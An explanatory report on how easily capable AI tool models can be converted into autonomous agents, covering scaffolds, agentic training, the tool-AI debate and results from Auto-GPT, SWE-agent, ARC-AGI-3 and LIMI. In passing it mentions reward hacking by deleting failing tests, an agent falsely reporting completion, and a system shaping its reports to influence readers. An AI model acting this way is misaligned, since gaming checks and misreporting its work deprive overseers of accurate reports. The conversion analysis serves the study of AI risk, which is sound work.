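# How quickly a capable AI tool can be turned into an autonomous agent

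## Tool models, agents and what conversion involves

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Most people know them as programs that answer questions, but developers can also let them run commands, edit files, send messages and carry on for hours. A *tool model* is an AI model that people use only to answer requests, with a person deciding what to do with each answer. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and reacting to their results without a person approving each one. *Conversion* is everything someone does to turn a tool model into an agent, and it takes time, money, computing, data and skilled labour. An old claim in AI safety is that it takes almost none of these. If this is right, a company or government that keeps only tool models could turn them into agents at any time with little effort.

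### One bug, fixed twice

Suppose a small online shop's checkout page crashes whenever the basket is empty. The programmer fixing it opens a chat model, pastes in the error message and the function she suspects, and asks what is wrong. She gets back an explanation that the function divides by the number of items, and a suggested check for zero. She copies the check into the file and runs the shop's tests. One fails because another part of the program needs a price and now gets nothing. She pastes the failure into the chat, gets a second version, tries it, sees the tests pass and saves the change.

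Now suppose that she hands the job to an agent. She types "Fix the checkout crash on an empty basket and make sure the tests pass" and goes to lunch. The model first outputs a request to search the code for "basket". A small program runs the search and sends the result back. The model then outputs requests to open a file, change two lines and run the tests. The same test fails, so the program sends the failure message back to the model, which outputs a corrected edit, and the tests pass.

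The model can be identical in both stories, down to the last of its weights, the numbers that training sets. What someone added around it is a short list:

- a goal that stays in place for the whole job;
- tools, meaning commands that the model can call for (search, open, edit, run the tests);
- a program that carries out those calls and returns the results, which the programmer had done by hand with copy and paste;
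- a running record of everything so far;
- a rule for stopping;
- permission to change the files without asking.

Everything here except the permission is ordinary software. Together it makes up the *scaffold*, the program around a model that feeds it observations, runs the actions it chooses and repeats. Many sources call it a harness. Permission is a decision someone makes, and it comes in degrees. An agent working on a spare copy of the shop's code is still being tested. Putting an agent to work on real systems, such as the shop's live site, is called *fielding*.

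The list does not include competence. A model that loses track of its task after five steps, or tries the same failed edit forty times, fits into the same scaffold but produces nothing useful.

### Three properties of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) breaks agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. The paper uses them to work out what to leave out of a non-agentic system, which it calls Scientist AI, but the same properties also show what a developer would need to add to turn a tool into an agent.

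*Affordances* are the actions open to a system, which determine what changes it can bring about. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for some outcomes over others and the capacity to maintain it. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. *Intelligence* covers knowledge, learning, memory and reasoning.

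A model's affordances come almost entirely from its scaffold. The chat model in the bug story could only show text to the programmer until a few dozen lines of code gave it free access to her files. Training also contributes, because models learn there to use commands correctly, and a command that a model keeps calling wrongly adds no real affordance. Intelligence comes mainly from training. Search results and stored notes can extend what a model knows, but a scaffold cannot turn a model that can't program into a good programmer.

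Bengio and colleagues hold that a language model trained only to reproduce the patterns of human text is not goal-directed. Developers usually add that property afterwards, by training the model to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly. But Bengio and colleagues also point out that a scaffold can supply a goal without this extra training. It writes the goal into the model's input at every step, and the output is then a sample of what a human with that goal would presumably have written. Holding a goal also takes some persistent state to keep track of it, and the scaffold's running record can serve as that state. Whether a goal supplied this way still guides the model's output after two hundred steps is an empirical question, and much of the effort needed for conversion depends on the answer.

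### The agent loop

Stripped to its skeleton, the scaffold from the bug story looks like this:

```
record = [goal, list_of_tools]
steps = 0
while steps < 50:
    output = model(record)
    record.append(output)
    if output.is_final_answer:
        break
    result = run(output.tool_call)
    record.append(result)
    steps = steps + 1
```

On the pass where the test fails, the record already holds the goal, the list of tools, and the search, file opening and first edit with their results. The scaffold sends all of it to the model, whose weights have not changed since the previous call and hold no memory of it. The model returns a line or two of reasoning and a call to run the tests. The scaffold adds this output to the record, checks whether it is a final answer and, since it is not, runs the tests. It then adds what they printed: eleven passed, one failed, and the error message. The counter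 goes up by one. Here, "reacting to results" means only that the model's input on the next pass includes the failure. When the loop stops, the full record of the attempt at the task, including its reasoning, tool calls and results, is called a *trajectory*.

Adding one line before `run` that waits for a person to approve the call turns the program back into a tool model with a convenient interface. On the software side, the gap between a tool and an agent is therefore as small as people say. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn their own non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers through external scaffolding, and feeding the new observations back in.

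The ten lines leave out some work. `run` needs limits on what a command may touch and how long it may take. On long jobs, `record` outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once, so the agent needs a way to summarise what came before. The biggest unknown, however, is in `model`.

### What training adds

*Agentic training* means training on multi-step tasks with tools, and it comes in two forms.

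*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on examples of the behaviour that the developer wants. For conversion, the examples are trajectories in which a person or a stronger model completes a task with tools. The training program adjusts the weights to make the text in these examples more probable, by minimising the sum of −log p(yₜ | everything before yₜ) over the pieces of text yₜ that the model should have written. Developers commonly leave tool results out of the sum because the model does not have to write them. Training can require little computing if there are few examples, but getting good examples takes labour. The model learns from the situations that its demonstrators encountered, so if they made no mistakes, the examples do not show it how to recover from one.

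In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model tries tasks, and the training program adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The goal is to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For bug-fixing, a developer might collect a few thousand broken programs, have the model attempt each one eight times, run the tests, score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and raise the probability of what the model did in the successful attempts. This gives the model practice on its own mistakes, which demonstrations may lack. RL also needs tasks that a program can score, machines to run all the attempts, and a scoring rule that the model cannot satisfy by, say, deleting the failing test. The model must also succeed now and then, because if all eight attempts fail, they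 score the same and the training program has no better attempt to favour. The resources RL needs therefore depend on how strong the model was to begin with.

### Three starting points

A figure for the cost of conversion means little until it comes with a starting point, and there are three that matter.

A company may have **a model with agentic training that it uses as a tool**, for example through a chat window. To convert it into an agent, the company only has to add a scaffold and give the model permission to act. The claim that this has "near-zero cost" refers to programming time and access, and it is nearly true by definition because it leaves out the earlier expense of the training trajectories and practice. The model may still be unreliable at the particular job.

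The starting point may instead be **a strong model without agentic training**, such as one trained on a lot of text about fixing bugs but with little or no practice fixing them with tools. In this case, the claim that conversion is quick means either that a scaffold alone is enough or that a small amount of agentic training closes the gap. Both could be false. The answer depends on how much of the skill of acting the model has already learned from text, which has to be tested.

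There may also be **no strong model yet**, in which case conversion has to wait for one. If that wait is counted, the time and effort needed for conversion are not near zero. If it is left out, the estimate describes one of the other two starting points. A group that can buy, copy or download a strong model avoids the wait and moves immediately to whichever of those two starting points matches the model it acquires.

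For a nuclear programme, *breakout time* is the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The AI counterpart is the time from the order to convert a tool until a usable agent exists. *Latency* means having the means to build something quickly without having built it. *Hedging* means deliberately keeping a latent capability as insurance, without building or deploying the thing itself. A firm with an agentically trained model offered through a chat window has a lot of latency, whether or not it intends this as a hedge.

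### The tool AI debate, 2011 to 2016

The claim that a tool can easily be turned into an agent is older than the models it is now applied to. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is an email exchange about the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI, between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer sympathetic to the institute. Karnofsky imagined a general AI that works like Google Maps, and wrote it out as a short program. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the best score. Tallinn asked whether it would not be "rather trivial" to add a main loop that uses the predictor to maximise some explicit goal. "Probably though not definitely", Karnofsky answered. He thought a loop that can only send packets of data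 might not accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied human. His doubt was about the system's means of acting, since both men had assumed its intelligence.

Karnofsky made the case publicly in 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. The passage on tools, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes two steps. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent executes the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the second step, they can choose the summary. He meant this as reassurance, since it implies that most agent designs have a safer tool version. Readers noticed that it also implies a tool can be turned into an agent with little work. In the discussion thread *What exactly is the difference between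 a "tool" and an "agent"*, one commenter made the conversion by replacing every "display the plan" with "execute the plan", provided that planning can be decoupled from both. Another rejected that condition, arguing that reporting a plan is already an act and that a powerful enough system could choose its report for the effect on the reader.

The proviso only partly fits language models. The bug-fixing agent never had a complete plan to display, because nobody knew the test would fail until it ran. Each single step is still separable, which is why the approval line works. The two-step picture also leaves out the skill of recovering from a bad result, which a model that has only written plans may lack.

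Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the same year. He mainly objected that Karnofsky's program left the hard parts to functions that nobody knew how to write: grasping what the user wants, modelling the world, finding a good plan without trying every action, and explaining it to a person who may be unable to check it. He was writing about safety, but he also remarked, almost in passing, that a planning oracle and an acting agent would resemble each other far more on the inside than on the outside. If so, someone who has built one has already done most of the work of building the other.

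In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between oracles, which answer questions, genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next, and sovereigns, which act on an open-ended mandate. A commenter in *Superintelligence 16*, part of an online reading group, quotes a definition of a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". *Superintelligence 15*, from the same group, summarizes Bostrom as thinking that each type could more or less emulate the others. That would make conversion possible, but it doesn't establish how quickly it could be done. The group's guide listed how likely the types are to turn into one another as a subject for further research.

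In 2011, Karnofsky remarked that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless they hook the car up to it, which he called "neither easy nor tempting". People conflate these two claims. Temptation affects whether anyone will order the conversion. Breakout time depends only on how difficult the conversion is, which determines how long it takes and how much it costs.

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the fullest account of why people are tempted to turn tools into agents. The economic half of its argument rests on Amdahl's law, which describes how bottlenecks limit a system's speed. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can at most double the system's speed. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the human. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on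 the Singularity Institute* described the same progression in his own work, where a script that reliably answers a question soon gets the power to act on the answer. He added that learning to build such scripts without causing damage had taken him long experience and many errors, and that they still surprised him, a difficulty the ten-line loop does not show.

The other half of Gwern's argument, which is about intelligence, counts against easy conversion. He argues that agents will also be better at pure inference, because a system that learns to choose actions can also learn which data to gather and how long to compute. An agent can always serve as a tool by declining to act, but it does not follow that a tool can serve as an agent. If practice at acting teaches a model things it would not otherwise learn, then a strong model without agentic training lacks them, and wrapping it in a loop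 will not supply them.

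## Adding a loop and tools: Auto-GPT, SWE-agent and ARC-AGI-3

Programmers have been testing Gwern's point in public since the spring of 2023. They keep a model's weights fixed, change the program around it, and see how much more the model gets done.

### Auto-GPT

Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, published Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest model. A user typed in a name, a role and up to five goals, such as comparing well-reviewed headphones and saving the comparison to a file. Auto-GPT added these to the model's input, along with a list of commands for searching the web, opening a page, writing a file, running code and starting a helper model. It prompted GPT-4 to reply in a fixed format with its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command. The program ran that command and then prompted GPT-4 again, repeating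 the process in a loop.

GPT-4's standard version could read only about 8,000 tokens (pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word) at a time. Auto-GPT therefore stored older results in a database and retrieved whichever seemed most relevant to the current step. By default it waited for the user to approve each command, but in "continuous mode" it ran commands without approval.

Auto-GPT is an excellent example of the old claim that a capable AI tool can quickly be turned into an autonomous agent. One developer with no access to the weights had the world's strongest model running in a loop about two weeks after its release. Within a few more weeks, Auto-GPT was among the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

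But Auto-GPT was a poor agent. It could finish short jobs, such as running a few web searches and summarizing the results. On longer ones, users saw it repeat searches, write plans for making plans, or announce success without having produced anything. At GPT-4's launch price of three cents per thousand input tokens, a step that filled the model's context window cost about 24 cents, so fifty such steps cost about $12, whether or not they made any progress.

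Either the model or the scaffold could have caused the loops, though people usually conclude that a scaffold cannot supply ability that the model lacks. GPT-4 had learned from text and from people's ratings of its answers, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it had much practice at long tasks with tools. It therefore looks like a strong model without agentic training, which would explain the loops. But if the database failed to return the note that a search was finished, even a very capable model might repeat the search. Users' anecdotes can't show which explanation is right, so answering the question requires an experiment that keeps the model fixed, varies the scaffold and counts the successes.

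### SWE-agent

SWE-bench, which a group led from Princeton published in October 2023, made this kind of counting possible. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 popular Python packages. For each task, the model gets a real report of a fault or missing feature (an *issue*) and the package's code from before the issue was resolved. The model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes, and it gets no credit if any of them fail. Researchers often use smaller versions, such as SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 self-contained bug fixes, and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks that people screened for quality.

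Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, tested GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, on the tasks in three setups. In the retrieval-only setup, the model worked as a tool model. A search program picked the files that best matched the issue, and the model wrote its fix in a single attempt without running anything. In the plain-shell setup, the model worked in a loop with a Linux shell, a program that runs typed commands. The third setup, SWE-agent, added commands the team had designed for a language model.

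| Setup for GPT-4 Turbo | Worked example in the input | SWE-bench Lite tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | no | 2.67% |
| Loop with a plain shell | no | 7.33% |
| Loop with a plain shell | yes | 11.00% |
| Loop with SWE-agent's interface | no | 16.3% |
| Loop with SWE-agent's interface | yes | 18.00% |

With the same weights, the score rose almost sevenfold from the first row to the last. On the full set of 2,294 tasks, it rose from 1.31% to 12.47%. More than half of the gain on Lite came from the loop, the shell and a worked example, which take little effort to set up. The paper's figure of 10.7 percentage points for the interface's contribution compares SWE-agent with a worked example to a shell without one. The difference is 7 points when both have the example. The average cost per solved task on Lite rose from 13 cents with retrieval to $1.67 with SWE-agent.

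The interface mostly protected the model from its own mistakes. A file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. Searches returned at most 50 matches, and if there were more, the interface prompted the model to narrow its query. An editing command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result, and a checker rejected edits that broke the program's syntax. SWE-agent also shortened all but the last five results to one line each. Removing the editing command cut the score from 18% to 10.3%, and removing only the syntax checker cut it to 15%. Some tools lowered the score. When Yang and colleagues copied the search function of ordinary code editors, which steps through matches one by one, the agent went through every match until it used up its budget or context window. It scored 12%, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search tool.

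Yang and colleagues also measured the kind of loop that Auto-GPT's users had complained about. At least one edit failed in just over half of the runs on the full set. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failure. The team had another model sort the failed runs on Lite by cause. It attributed 23.4% to chains of failed edits, which a better editor might prevent, and 52% to fixes that were wrong or too narrow. A better file viewer is unlikely to prevent many of the latter, and the team doubted that a bigger budget would help much either, because successful runs tended to finish early.

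The experiment therefore supports a weaker version of the lesson from Auto-GPT. A scaffold can bring out a good deal of ability that goes unused in a chat window, but the model still limits what the agent can do. Yang and colleagues also tried weaker models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which were subpar as agents, partly because many of them could not process enough text at once.

OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-4 Turbo. Since June 2023 it had been fine-tuning its models to write correctly formatted calls to single functions, which is quite different from training them to repair software over a dozen steps. SWE-agent solved about one task in eight with GPT-4 Turbo, and this is probably the best measurement of what a scaffold alone does for a strong model with little or no agentic training.

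### A hundred lines

In 2025 the same team released mini-SWE-agent, which drops nearly all of this. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, and the SWE-agent developers count roughly another hundred for the model connection, the working environment and the script that starts it. The model has one tool, the bash shell. Gulati (2025) points out in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* that the model doesn't need to support function calling, because the program extracts commands from the model's ordinary text. According to *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), a single step may contain several commands, which the program runs in an isolated environment.

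Using Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, mini-SWE-agent solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, according to the agent's developers. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) presents this result and SWE-agent's 10.7 points as conflicting answers to whether coding agents need special tools. The difference in dates resolves most of the conflict. The SWE-agent team says that models became more capable, which made much of the 2024 tooling unnecessary.

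The table above supports them. The plain-shell agent of 2024 was much the same program as mini-SWE-agent, with a loop, a shell and a running record, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of SWE-bench Lite with it. Lite and Verified contain different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain most of a gap this wide. Since the scaffold hardly changed, most of the improvement must have come from the model.

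Researchers now use mini-SWE-agent because it adds so little to the model. The SWE-bench team runs a separate leaderboard on it to compare models rather than scaffolds, and *ProgramBench* (2026) uses it for the same reason. *CrossSWE* (2026), which tests changes that span several code repositories, ran GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three other recent models in it, with a limit of 300 steps and $10 per run. *You don't need long context* (2026) turned it into a general agent by replacing its instructions about software with broader ones. In this version, when the conversation grows too long, the scaffold prompts the model to stop and write a handover note with its progress, evidence, failed attempts and next command, then starts a fresh conversation from the note.

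So anyone with access to a current model can have the software for an agent within an afternoon, but deploying it takes more work. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, concludes that most of what commercial scaffolds contain is overhead for benchmark purposes. This additional code prevents destructive actions on users' files, detects when the agent is stuck, recovers from errors and limits costs. None of these functions is scored on SWE-bench, where an agent that wrecks a disposable copy of a package only fails one task.

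There is also reason to discount the 74%. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified as a measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the full benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmarks, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Seeing problems in training raises scores, while faulty tests lower them. The training exposure matters more for judging how easily a model can be turned into an agent, because a model that remembers a published fix can pass without much skill at finding one.

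### How the skill got into the weights

Newer models are more capable both because they are better at programming and because their developers gave them practice at taking actions. Nobody has cleanly separated the two effects, but several results show that practice accounts for a good part of the improvement.

A small software company called bloop reached 71% on SWE-bench Verified with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by simplifying its scaffold. According to bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps*, its engineers removed their own custom tools and kept two, including bash, that Anthropic had fine-tuned the model to use. The simple scaffold worked so well because of that earlier training.

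In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a lecture on training language models, Lambert calls tool use "a trained skill" and cites results from an NVIDIA project called Polar. The same model solved 3.8% of SWE-bench Verified in the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 34.6% in a scaffold called Qwen Code. Reinforcement learning inside the Codex scaffold raised the model's score there to 26.4%, while the same training inside Qwen Code added only 0.6 points. Lambert thinks the model was already fluent in Qwen Code but had to learn Codex. The makers of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, deliberately trained it in several scaffolds because training in only one can overfit a model to that scaffold.

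*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) comes close to showing what happens without this practice. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On a sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, run with SWE-agent's scaffold, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 54% on its low reasoning setting, GPT-4.1 44%, DeepSeek V3 24% and DeepSeek R1 zero. R1 was one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, but DeepSeek had trained it by reinforcement learning mainly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming puzzles. DeepSeek acknowledged at its release that R1 was worse than V3 at calling functions and producing structured output.

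R1 is therefore a good example of a strong model without agentic training, and it scored zero in the loop. This doesn't prove that R1 couldn't find the bugs. All 50 attempts cost only $4.16, so the runs were probably short, and the model may have kept writing commands in a form the scaffold could not use. If so, a scaffold that accepted more formats or a little fine-tuning might have closed much of the gap. Two projects that appear later did change the weights, LIMI with 78 demonstrations and DeepSWE with reinforcement learning.

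Even models with agentic training can fail in an unsuitable scaffold. OpenAI trained o4-mini to use tools, but it scored 54% in SWE-agent's scaffold and 6% in a general-purpose one that Kapoor and colleagues had built to work across benchmarks. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on these tasks. The claim that a hundred lines are enough therefore applies to particular models in a scaffold that suits them.

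### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, an organisation that builds tests of general intelligence. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. It then has to reach the goal, ideally in no more moves than a person would need. The foundation found that people can solve all the games.

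In July 2026, OpenAI engineers investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished a Pokémon game, did so badly at these puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to two features of the official scaffold. After every move, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work the game out again each time. The scaffold also cut off the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

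OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but the mechanism is plausible. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the official scaffold ran GPT-5.6 Sol under conditions it had not been trained for.

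ARC Prize then tested both approaches itself. On 3 September 2026, the day that GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers, it published results for this model in two scaffolds. In its Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, as OpenAI's own products do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at six settings of reasoning effort, for the games it does not make public:

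| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two figures usually quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, maximum for the Standard harness and high for the Adapter. The Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, with runs costing about $17,000 to $23,000, compared with about $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the lower figure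 came from the Standard harness.

The Adapter keeps what the model has already worked out available to it. It contains no knowledge of the games and no method for solving them, so it does not seem to supply the ability itself. The gain in the row for no reasoning effort is harder to explain, because there should be little hidden reasoning to keep. That gain presumably comes from how the Adapter handles the rest of the conversation, but ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

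A low score in one scaffold is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something. Tests of how dangerous a tool model would be as an agent have the same problem, because someone could later build a better scaffold without changing the weights. The resulting improvement might be large. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own scaffold, compared with an official 30.16%. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, and the comparison holds only if both scores come from the same games.

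The models behind all of these ARC-AGI-3 results already had agentic training. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize itself stresses that they leave out much of the complexity of the real world.

### Seven scaffolds, one task

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents in seven scaffolds on the same office-style chore. The agent had to find a particular issue in a private GitHub repository, create a branch (a separate line of changes), apply a correction that the researchers supplied, save it, open a request to merge it, and report how many files a folder contained. There was no bug to diagnose, so the task mainly tested whether an agent could carry out a procedure. The researchers ignored the agents' own claims of success and instead checked three conditions in the repository and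 the reported file count.

They used five models but did not run every model in every scaffold. The table gives the runs that met all four conditions and the median amount of text that a successful run sent to the model.

| Scaffold | Runs completed | Median input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| pi | 4 of 4 | 14,660 |
| Tau | 4 of 4 | 16,459 |
| Hermes | 7 of 8 | 75,352 |
| Codex | 6 of 8 | 92,639 |
| opencode | 7 of 8 | 131,649 |
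| Claude Code | 5 of 6 | 260,170 |
| qwen-code | 7 of 8 | 288,808 |

Most runs succeeded in every scaffold, but the amount of input varied twentyfold. Much of the difference comes from the instructions and tool descriptions that a scaffold resends at every step. Claude Code, for instance, starts with about 22,000 tokens before the task is added. The two scaffolds that used the least input, pi and Tau, are minimal programs that a developer can read in an afternoon. Tau's author independently rewrote pi's design in another programming language, so their similar results suggest that the design itself keeps the input small.

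The most extreme case involved a model with 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single workstation. It finished the job in Tau with 17,416 input tokens, but in Codex it needed 108 tool calls and 2,418,828 input tokens, 139 times as many. In that run, Codex was also connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for outside services to offer tools to an agent, and it sent all 44 of GitHub's tool descriptions with every request. Alier Forment and colleagues tried to measure how MCP's token use compares with that of typed commands, but the ratios ranged from less than half to 29 times, too widely to give a clear answer.

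The high completion rate is partly due to the choice of task. The researchers' first version was too easy and most agents failed the second, so they settled on one that agents of mid-2026 could do. They ran most configurations only once. When they repeated those with locally run models three times, token use typically varied by a factor of 1.5, and in one case by 5.4, so the twentyfold gap is real but smaller gaps may be noise. Tau's only failure in twenty attempts across both rounds occurred in these repeats. The agent opened a merge request, reported the right number of files and exited without an error, but never applied the correction.

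Even the expensive scaffolds cost little to run. At list prices, the median successful run cost about one cent in pi and 33 cents in Claude Code, though the two scaffolds were used with different mixes of models. But these models almost certainly had agentic training. Lambert describes practice with tools as the centre of work on leading models by 2026, and the 27-billion-parameter model comes from a family that its developer markets for agent work. The study shows how cheaply such models can be used as agents, but its results can't be extended to models without that training.

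### AutoOnboarder: an agent that fits out another agent

Adapting a scaffold to a new job normally takes a skilled programmer. In *AutoOnboarder*, Arora and Liu (2026) tried to give this work to an agent. They tested it on the paperwork for genetic sequencing, which American insurers often require patients to get approved in advance. An agent doing this job logs in to a simulated doctors' portal, reads a patient's record, and either fills in a form with 37 fields or stops and reports a flaw that makes the request invalid, such as a sample dated before the patient's birth.

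They picked this job because of an earlier finding from their laboratory. When researchers asked leading models directly whether a patient record contained an error, the models caught 91% of the errors. When the same models had to operate a browser and submit the form, they caught fewer than 0.5%. Anyone who had tested the models only by asking them questions would have badly overestimated how well they performed as agents.

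In AutoOnboarder, a coding agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8) gets 20 example cases and 12 rounds. In each round, it makes one change to the worker agent's instructions, scaffold code or choice of model. It runs all 20 cases, reads the logs and feedback, and keeps or undoes the change. Arora and Liu test the result on 180 cases that the coding agent has never seen. The score averages the share of valid requests with every field correct and the share of flawed requests where the worker stops for the right reason.

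The starting worker, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.319 and cost 93 cents per case. The best worker that AutoOnboarder produced scored 0.501 and cost about 3 cents per case. But when Arora and Liu ran the whole procedure three times with the same examples, the scores were 0.323, 0.501 and 0.199. The three workers submitted forms for 18, 37 and 2 of the 39 valid requests.

AutoOnboarder may swap the model, so these gains do not all come from better use of the same weights. One run isolated that effect by keeping the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna and the original scaffold and changing only the instructions. The score rose from 0.028 to 0.409. Almost all of the improvement came from catching flawed requests, and the worker still filled in only 2 of the 39 valid forms perfectly. Scores also varied enough between repeats that any single run is unreliable.

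Other models never got that far. Of the 24 rounds in which the coding agent changed the model, 15 ended in a crash or a discarded change, often because a cheap model could not produce output in the format the browser scaffold required. The coding agent seldom tried to fix this by changing the scaffold. It edited the scaffold's code in at most two rounds of any run, even after Arora and Liu explicitly told it to use all its options.

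Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna are both recent models that their makers sell for use in agents, so AutoOnboarder too most likely relies on models already trained for agentic work. The procedure needed only 20 examples and did not change any weights, but Arora and Liu consider none of the resulting workers dependable enough for real clinical use. One worker submitted 37 valid requests and another submitted 2. Someone who ran the procedure once would have to test their worker on new cases to find out which of these they had, and a single case could take more than half an hour.

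## Fine-tuning on 78 demonstrations: LIMI

When a better scaffold isn't enough, the next cheapest step is to change the weights by supervised fine-tuning on recordings of an agent that already works. In *LIMI* ("Less Is More for Intelligent Agency"), published in September 2025, a group led from Shanghai claimed that this takes very little data. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on 78 examples. Its score on AgencyBench, a test of agent work, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. The team concludes more generally that autonomy comes from choosing demonstrations well rather than from having many of them.

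LIMI's name follows those of two earlier projects. In 2023 LIMA used 1,000 examples to teach a raw language model to behave like an assistant, and in 2025 LIMO used 817 worked solutions to improve a model's mathematics. The usual explanation is that the model already has the ability, and a few examples are enough to bring it out. But such results depend on the test. *LIMIT* (2023) compared models fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with others fine-tuned on much larger sets of instructions. The LIMA models did better when GPT-4 judged their answers, but worse on standard exams such as MMLU, which tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

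### Making the demonstrations

Each of the 78 examples consists of a query and the trajectory that followed. The queries are long assignments. In one printed in the paper, the task is to build the board game Gomoku as a web page in five stages, from drawing the board to adding a computer opponent that plans several moves ahead within a time limit.

Sixty of the queries came from the real work of developers and researchers, and a substantial share of the research queries came from the team's own papers. The other 18 were based on GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to code). The team picked 100 repositories with more than 10,000 stars each and collected 1,000 pull requests from each. It dropped those that were long or touched only documentation, then sampled 100 per repository. GPT-5 wrote a query to match each pull request, and four doctoral students in computer science checked the match.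 This produced several thousand usable queries, from which the team chose the 18 that best fitted its two themes, software development and research.

Four doctoral students then worked through all 78 assignments with GPT-5, which ran as an agent in a command-line scaffold called SII CLI. They kept collecting attempts at each assignment until one succeeded. The trajectories average 42,400 tokens, and the longest is 152,000. They include errors and their repairs, so a model trained on them can also learn how to recover from mistakes. They also contain the students' feedback, so the behaviour that GLM-4.5 learned to imitate was not fully autonomous.

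### What the training cost

The 78 trajectories contain about 3.3 million tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token, so a single pass over the data takes roughly

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so one pass would take it less than half an hour. Counting all 355 billion parameters raises that to about five hours at most. Ten passes of five hours come to 50 chip-hours, or $150 at $3 an hour. The real cost was surely higher, though even ten times as much would be only $1,500. The estimate leaves out the overhead of coordinating the dozens of chips needed to hold a model of this size during training, and some of the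 computation for long texts.

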